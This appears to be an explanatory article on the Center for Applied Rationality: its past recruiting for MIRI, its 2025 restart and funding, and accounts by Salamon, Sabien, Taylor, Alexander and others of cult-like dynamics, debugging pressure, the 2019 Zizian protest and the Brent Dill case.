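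Salamon, who also sat on MIRI's board, went further in another comment, saying that in practice she used to be trying to help MIRI recruit and was mostly not trying to develop an art of rationality. This could be true even if Sabien was right about how the staff spent their time, since he could have been building classes for their own sake while she used the same workshops to look for researchers.

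CFAR stopped recruiting for MIRI mainly because MIRI had dropped the research programs it was hiring for. The pandemic had also closed the workshops. In 2021 Salamon was still interested in running events like AIRCS if other groups would help pay for them.

### Salamon's account of December 2025

In the post that opened CFAR's December 2025 fundraiser, Salamon wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk. She said they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety efforts, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way.

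She says she was scared about AI all the time. At workshops she tried to put this aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI. She thought the guests most worth her attention and inviting back were those who were good at mathematics or computer science and thought in "MIRI-ish ways". She also favored people who were likely to donate to CFAR or an effective altruist organization, help organize the alumni, or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to care much about someone who was, for example, good at making things.

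By her account, other staff and community leaders judged people in much the same way, and the alumni community became narrower. She contrasts it with the people who commented on the blog Overcoming Bias and met in person between 2007 and 2011. She thinks they discussed ideas broadly and deeply without becoming a school of thought.

Her main complaint about the old workshops is that CFAR tried to do something "to" its guests. Many guests came so that CFAR would make them more rational and therefore better effective altruists, and some of the staff wanted them there for the same reason. An instructor with that goal had little attention for what the guest was noticing, and less reason to change their own mind. She also admits that she handled criticism badly. When someone publicly proposed a better plan, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it, or prevent such comments in the future, for instance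 by withholding information about how CFAR worked.

This confirms a good deal of the criticism, and it comes from a co-founder who often ran CFAR. She was also raising money in the post, and frankness about the old CFAR makes the new one look better. Her claims about the new workshops therefore deserve more skepticism than her account of the old ones, which fits the comments from 2021. She doesn't say that anyone lied to guests about AI or pressed them to work on it. Many guests with no talent for AI research may have noticed only that an instructor seemed distracted.

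Sabien's criticism is harsher. When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, he wrote in the comments that he had directly observed staff members who did not reliably put participants' interests first. He said they had other agendas, "which were often not made explicit". He thought this had caused no problem for at least 95 percent of participants, but that the rest risked being maneuvered for purposes they did not share. This is the strongest testimony that some staff concealed their aims, but Sabien did not name the people or say what their agendas were, so it may not concern AI.

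### What changed with the restart

The revived CFAR says it is not trying to recruit people for AI safety or to persuade them about AI policy. It has also stopped suggesting that guests and employees should make sacrifices for CFAR because this will somehow help with AI risk. Salamon plans to close the organization if it cannot survive on these terms. She says her motives partly concern AI safety and are "complicated", and she has promised a separate post about them.

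Other changes, including the new name, deal with CFAR's authority over guests and staff. All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them and makes it easier to ask whether CFAR should change or close, since they don't depend on it for their whole income or sense of purpose. Yudkowsky had told her that this kind of work needs to be mixed with other work, but she hadn't believed him. Instructors are supposed to offer techniques as experiments that guests judge for themselves.

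About two-thirds of the classes are old ones. The new third, which CFAR calls "honoring who-ness", is meant to stop people from using techniques to override parts of themselves they don't understand. The September notice listed planned material on pride in craftsmanship, on where people find the energy for hard or socially courageous work, and on logging moments when their own reactions surprise them. It also compared the mind to an economy, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how an economy combines the knowledge of many people.

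Salamon also proposed a new alumni community, partly to recover the energy of the early years. Every new guest would join automatically for a year or two, and could stay afterwards by volunteering, donating, paying a fee or making something for the others. Staff would therefore no longer choose who joins. The rule for staying would still favor people who are useful to CFAR, but everyone would know the rule.

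Salamon cites the November 2025 workshop and a tiny pilot at a summer camp as evidence that the changes worked. In November she felt relaxed around the guests, and another instructor, Jack Carroll, said that for the first time he liked them instead of feeling at war with them. Guests remarked more often than usual on how friendly rationalists were in person. They rated Questing, the paired exercise, highest, whereas similar activities had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked. Salamon says the problem of power over guests "looks solved".

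That is too confident after one full workshop, especially since most of the evidence is the instructors' impressions. The guests' ratings are somewhat better evidence, but none of this shows whether staff still favor potential AI researchers. CFAR could check by recording whom it invites back and why, and by asking guests a year later whether anyone had steered them toward a career.

Sabien had anticipated claims of reform, and said he would not put much weight on people's own word that they had stopped being manipulative. He would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. In June 2022 he had emailed one of the people he was worried about, advising them to stay out of any such project, and had received no answer. He declined to be more specific, saying he did not want to damage the community needlessly. A reader replied that details would probably do the community more good,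 because nobody can resolve or refute a warning without them. Another commenter said that earlier CFAR programs had helped them but had also often damaged people's thinking, because CFAR did not let newcomers help write the group's story about itself. This commenter thought repeated fixes had not addressed the underlying problem.

In her December post, Salamon acknowledged Sabien's opposition and quieter doubts from old friends and former colleagues. She said most responses she had heard were enthusiastic, and two former instructors had welcomed the return publicly. One reader, who had attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018, asked how the new version differed from the many retreats that try to remove emotional blocks, including Landmark. Salamon answered that CFAR was betting on combining work on feelings with careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs.

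### Paying for the new CFAR

The November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR had $129,000 on hand in December 2025, enough for about four months, and it wanted roughly $200,000 in new donations to get comfortably through 2026. It expected to lose about $130,600 on the four standard workshops it planned for the year. It also budgeted $72,000 for administration, about $25,000 for developing classes, and a net $20,000 to $50,000 for its venue in Bodega Bay, California, which it rents out to other groups. As a last resort, it could sell the venue and fund itself with the proceeds for a few years.

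The fundraiser fell short of its goal. In a later update on the funding site Manifund, CFAR listed only two workshops for 2026, the one held in January and one planned for September.

CFAR also reported two large grants from 2025 there, $166,000 from a private donor and $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, including a lot of AI safety research. CFAR's appeal on the same page begins by crediting its early workshops with prompting many people to move to the Bay Area and go into AI safety, though neither grant shows that a donor wanted recruits for the field.

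## The dispute over cult-like dynamics

When people call a group a cult, they usually mean that a leader controls what members think and do, that members lose touch with outsiders and give up most of their time or money, and that anyone who disagrees or leaves is punished. These traits come in degrees. Few people call armies or monasteries cults, though both demand obedience and long separations from family.

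Some writers therefore prefer "high-demand group", which describes what a group asks of its members without implying that it is sinister. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor used a similar phrase and added that such communities have benefits as well as harms. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan wrote about "dysfunctional" groups in order to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult.

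Checklists of warning signs don't settle the dispute. One LessWrong commenter scored the Zizians, a small splinter group hostile to CFAR and MIRI, at 7.5 on one list, including half a point for an item the commenter admitted being unable to judge. Adding up the items also gives a mild warning sign as much weight as a grave one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, declined to call another group a cult because he expected someone to produce a checklist it didn't meet. He thought the word implied that members could not simply conclude that the group was bad for them and leave. By that standard, CFAR's paying guests were fairly safe, since they went home after four and a half days, but its staff were less so, because their job, friends and sense of purpose could all depend on the same few people.

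### The protest of November 2019

On November 15, 2019, four people in black robes and Guy Fawkes masks blocked both entrances to Westminster Woods, a camp in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding a reunion for former guests and their families. Someone reported a gun. According to *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (Sonoma County Sheriff's Office, 2019), deputies and a SWAT team evacuated about 50 people and found no gun. They arrested the four on suspicion of false imprisonment, child endangerment and conspiracy, all felonies, along with lesser offenses.

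SFist's *Four People in Guy Fawkes Masks Scare Sonoma Retreat* (2019) quotes part of the protesters' flyer, in which they wrote that CFAR did "not appreciably develop novel rationality/mental tech" and that its founding premise, that people lacked the tools to think, had proved false long ago. The newsletter writer Max Read quotes a second page, which was mostly about MIRI. There the protesters argued, in a kind of verse, that aligning an AI means choosing its morality, and warned that "dark gods whisper lies of logical order."

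In these passages the protesters accused CFAR of failing at its job, which would not make it a cult. The accusation had some merit. CFAR's best-supported technique came from academic psychologists, and Sabien later wrote that he considered it "really really bad" that CFAR had published no substantially new material in his last year there or, as far as he knew, in the three years after that.

CFAR's organizers said they knew two of the four and had told them not to come to events. Taylor wrote that the arrests made her worry about violent responses to whistleblowers, partly because she had first heard that someone close to CFAR had reported the gun. She later understood that the camp's administrators had called the police that day, which is consistent with the sheriff thanking the camp staff for calling.

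One of the protesters blogged under the name Ziz, and outsiders later called the group Zizians. Brennan counts six violent deaths linked to the group, including that of a Border Patrol agent killed in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025. This violence is not evidence about how CFAR treated its guests or staff. If violence by an organization's enemies counted against it, anyone could discredit an organization by becoming violent. The violence also began years after the group had turned against CFAR. Brennan attributes it to an obscure version of decision theory on which one should always escalate when threatened, and CFAR's class schedule contains nothing like that.

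Ziz had earlier attended CFAR workshops, and Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* reports that Ziz and Salamon often went on long walks to discuss the danger of AI. In the same article, Salamon speaks of "doomsday cult dynamics" in the AI-risk scene. According to Read, a senior person at CFAR told Ziz that Ziz was likely to be "net negative" for the effort to deal with AI. If so, that was a harsh thing for a young newcomer to hear from people who believe that everyone's survival is at stake.

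### Taylor's comparison with Leverage Research

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage Research, which was trying to develop a complete theory of psychology. Leverage was separate from CFAR but part of the same Bay Area circles. Curzi wrote that trainers did intense psychological work on people they lived with or made funding decisions about. She also described group sessions of two to six hours in which members tried to identify and remove "demons" that they thought had come from rival factions. A supervisor told her that the founder, Geoff Anders, was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived.

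Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had gone to CFAR events, though she did not work for CFAR. She replied that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time. She described a psychotic break she had in October 2017, which involved psychedelics and led to a stay in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe she could destroy the world through subtle movements of her mind, and she connected this belief to a workplace where people told her that a blog post about AI might endanger everyone.

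Taylor's most direct complaint about CFAR concerned debugging, in which one person helps another find and change the habits, fears or beliefs behind a personal problem. Workshop guests do this in pairs, as equals. Taylor wrote that around MIRI and CFAR, people with more power tended to debug people with less. Salamon, who was then running CFAR, did a lot of debugging, and a friend of Taylor's observed that every conversation with her turned into a debugging session. Taylor had also heard that staff mixed debugging with disputes that could end in someone leaving CFAR. Therapists also have power over their clients, but she pointed out that they normally treat strangers. An employee is in a worse position if their boss knows their fears and can dismiss an objection as "defensive".

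Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve oneself psychologically until one became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. Salamon later clarified that this was some people's plan, but that people usually accepted it when others did not change themselves.

Most of what Taylor wrote about secrecy concerned MIRI. She wrote that managers there told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, so that no one would have to reveal that a project was secret. People also discouraged her from publishing her estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion would bring it sooner. But she also wrote that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of both MIRI and CFAR.

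Most of her evidence of "rarity narratives", her term for people's belief in their own unique importance, also came from MIRI. Several people told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky, and that MIRI could outpace everyone else because its people were "actually trying". She did not think such beliefs were always wrong, since small groups such as the early quantum physicists have changed history. But such beliefs can make a group insular and push its members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities.

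The wider community was responsible for much of the rest. Taylor spent most of her social life within it, often doing psychological work, and she and others drifted away from old friends and family who did not see why their work was so important. She did not describe anyone ordering them to break off contact.

Taylor's story about loyalty to a leader does involve CFAR. Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI, was criticizing the community's leaders, and Taylor remembered Salamon objecting that he was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that people would lose motivation unless they agreed on a single leader. This "seemed culty" to Taylor and some friends. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was encouraging only downvotes.

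Even so, Taylor rejected "cult" as the main way to understand either Leverage or her own experience. She thought the word made these groups seem much worse than ordinary companies, which she believed often damage their employees too. She did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander argued in a comment under the post that Taylor had left out the real cause. He described a circle around Vassar whose members saw ordinary society as hopelessly corrupt and tried to "jailbreak" people from it with difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics. He thought most of the people whose breakdowns Taylor had mentioned were involved with this circle or with the Zizians. In his account, the main connection with MIRI and CFAR was that Vassar's circle recruited from their social network.

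Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. He later added a correction after speaking with Vassar, who disagreed with his account. They agreed that several related breakdowns occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist community, and that Vassar had influenced some people there, though he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that other people had spread Vassar's ideas with bad results, and Vassar still denied it.

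Alexander's comment did a lot of damage to Taylor's credibility. By her count, her post fell from more than 200 points before the comment appeared to 61 by December, when the comment had 382. She replied that month in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) that she had been taking psychedelics, and had already sensed that people around her were acting harmfully, before she talked much with Vassar. Alexander had also said that Vassar's circle discouraged people from getting treatment. Taylor replied that friends who were in touch with Vassar had cared for her at home for a week and then sent her to a hospital, which she considered reasonable in retrospect. She tentatively guessed that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader at MIRI, had each contributed more to her breakdown than Vassar, though she thought it made little sense to blame individuals.

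She gave more weight to the job itself. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including scenarios in which an AI tortures enormous numbers of people. Its secrecy also kept her from finding out whether the secrecy was necessary.

Taylor knows far more than Alexander about what she was thinking in 2017, and her dates count against his simplest version of events. Neither can establish what caused her psychotic break, and there may have been several causes. But even if Taylor is right on every point, her second essay is mostly a case against MIRI. Her evidence that psychedelics were common in CFAR's circle includes a friend's remark that CFAR "can't legally recommend" a particular one. But Sabien, a former CFAR employee, said that staff immediately discouraged the subject when guests or volunteers raised it, and another former employee recalled Salamon warning that psychedelics were destabilizing.

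### What CFAR's staff remembered

A pseudonymous commenter, apparently a former employee, made harsher claims about CFAR itself. They wrote that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by leaders, while leaders could refuse to be debugged. They also said staff had to attend circles, group conversations about feelings that CFAR also used at its recruiting workshops. They described strong pressure to defer to Salamon and a habit of looking down on outsiders as "normies".

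Sabien recognized some of this. He remembered fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues in his three years there, none of which he had pushed for. But circling was compulsory, and when new hires joined, the staff had to stay as open in front of them as they had been with people they trusted. He boycotted the circles for several months, until he was told attending was part of his job. The claim about outsiders did not match his experience at all, since his friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he was at CFAR.

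Another employee, who worked there from 2016 to 2020, rejected most of the account. CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, he wrote, and they took turns leading projects, so "rank-and-file" was misleading. He said he had deep conversations with Salamon about once every four months and could always decline them. He also admitted that early on he had deferred to her too much, and might change direction in life at her suggestion without really understanding why.

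Salamon conceded more than either of them. She could think of at least three people who had a lot of debugging "sort of forced on them" as an expected part of their jobs or check-in meetings. She called this predictably harmful, and said therapists had long recognized the danger in their standard ethical rules. She thought it had happened more in the early years. She offered to supply email addresses if someone trustworthy wanted to survey past and present staff anonymously, which would have provided much better evidence than a comment thread.

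She also agreed that people had deferred to her too much, and explained how she had contributed. She would hide her own opinions, listen to someone's view, and produce evidence against it until they gave up and deferred to her, which "on some level" was what she wanted. She put sharing information widely with staff at the top of her list of things she would do differently, because she had partly used the lack of it to control people. Her own account is the strongest evidence of unhealthy influence at CFAR.

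Salamon had first written that Taylor's post spoke for her. Two colleagues objected that this made CFAR sound as bad as Leverage, and one pointed out that CFAR had not required staff to sign agreements against speaking badly of it. In a follow-up comment, a writer who was apparently also Salamon guessed that a random American who watched both groups would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at CFAR or MIRI. But she suspected that CFAR, like the average workplace, had done more than a tenth as much damage as Leverage to most employees' "basic human capacities". One of the colleagues changed his description of Leverage from "an order of magnitude worse" to "substantially worse" because the number gave a false impression of rigor. He kept his estimate that superiors at Leverage spent at least ten times as many hours debugging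 subordinates.

These figures are guesses by people at CFAR, who had an obvious interest in Leverage looking worse, though Salamon was more willing than her colleagues to criticize CFAR. Taylor did not want to focus on which group was worse, but she thought Leverage was better in one respect, because its members could discuss their strange ideas about mental influence fairly openly, whereas people around MIRI and CFAR called others crazy for taking such ideas seriously. Leverage is also a low standard. A CFAR employee who could not comfortably refuse to discuss their fears with the boss had a real grievance, regardless of what happened at Leverage.

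Salamon's warning about long stays in workshop-like settings also applied to CFAR's own staff. She explained that people need ordinary work and daily life to find out whether a change in their thinking helps and to settle back into themselves. Someone who spends much of the year at workshops keeps making changes without that check. CFAR planned to try sabbatical months and a different pattern of rest days for its staff.

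People who saw nothing wrong may have been poorly placed to notice problems. One commenter suggested that people avoid misbehaving in front of colleagues who would object. Sabien answered that this had "literally happened" to him with Brent Dill, a volunteer at several CFAR events. Sabien believed Dill had cultivated him as a shield.

A former partner had accused Dill of abuse, but in April 2018 CFAR's leaders followed a disputes panel's advice not to ban him. The panel's report to them had left out the allegations. When three public posts about him appeared that September, CFAR provisionally banned him and disbanded the panel. In a 2019 statement, CFAR called the abuse allegations credible and said it had been wrong to let him assist at a 2017 program for high school students. During that program, he invited a minor to leave early and join him at Burning Man. Staff stopped the plan, and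 CFAR believed that no student had been harmed, but its leaders had ignored earlier warnings about his behavior.

### Why the community produces such groups

Brennan tried to explain why some rationalist groups go wrong and others do not. They interviewed ten people associated with groups including Leverage, the Zizians and Dill's Burning Man camp, and spoke with others who remembered the community's early years. Members of the worst groups described days filled with talk about psychology and one another. One recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of future selfishness. In healthier groups, people learned to drive, got programming jobs or wrote fiction. The pattern also held within Leverage, where a team developing a cryptocurrency did better than teams that spent ten hours at a time on psychological debugging.

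CFAR seemed at first to be an exception, since it worked on psychology all the time. Brennan concluded that it had occasionally blurred the line between developing classes, managing people and giving therapy, but far less than Leverage had. It tried new techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and did not hold eight-hour debugging sessions. Brennan also credits CFAR with keeping only the techniques that seemed to make guests happier and better off. But Salamon, who is probably better informed, recalls that classes survived largely because the staff believed in them.

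The central finding is plausible, but the cause could also run the other way, since people in a group that is falling apart have plenty of reason to talk about it. Ten interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since Brennan chose groups that were already notorious. Brennan is also a rationalist, and says the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. These connections probably made the interviewees more candid, but they also make it harder for Brennan to be impartial.

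Read, who writes from outside the community, blames rationalism itself. He thinks it attracts people who feel inadequate, want friends and self-improvement, and will follow an argument to a strange conclusion. In his view, they lack the useful habit of dismissing an idea because it "sounds nuts". Brennan partly agrees, writing that many newcomers want a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and give them a role in saving humanity.

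Read is less reliable on CFAR itself. He writes that it avoids talking much about AI, although it had publicly made AI safety its focus years earlier. He says he lacks the patience to resolve the dispute between Taylor and Alexander, but that it all sounds "pretty culty" to him. He also places rationalism in a line of Californian movements that includes est, Scientology and the Manson Family. Salamon would accept part of the comparison with est, but Read cites nothing in CFAR's conduct to support the comparison with the Manson Family.
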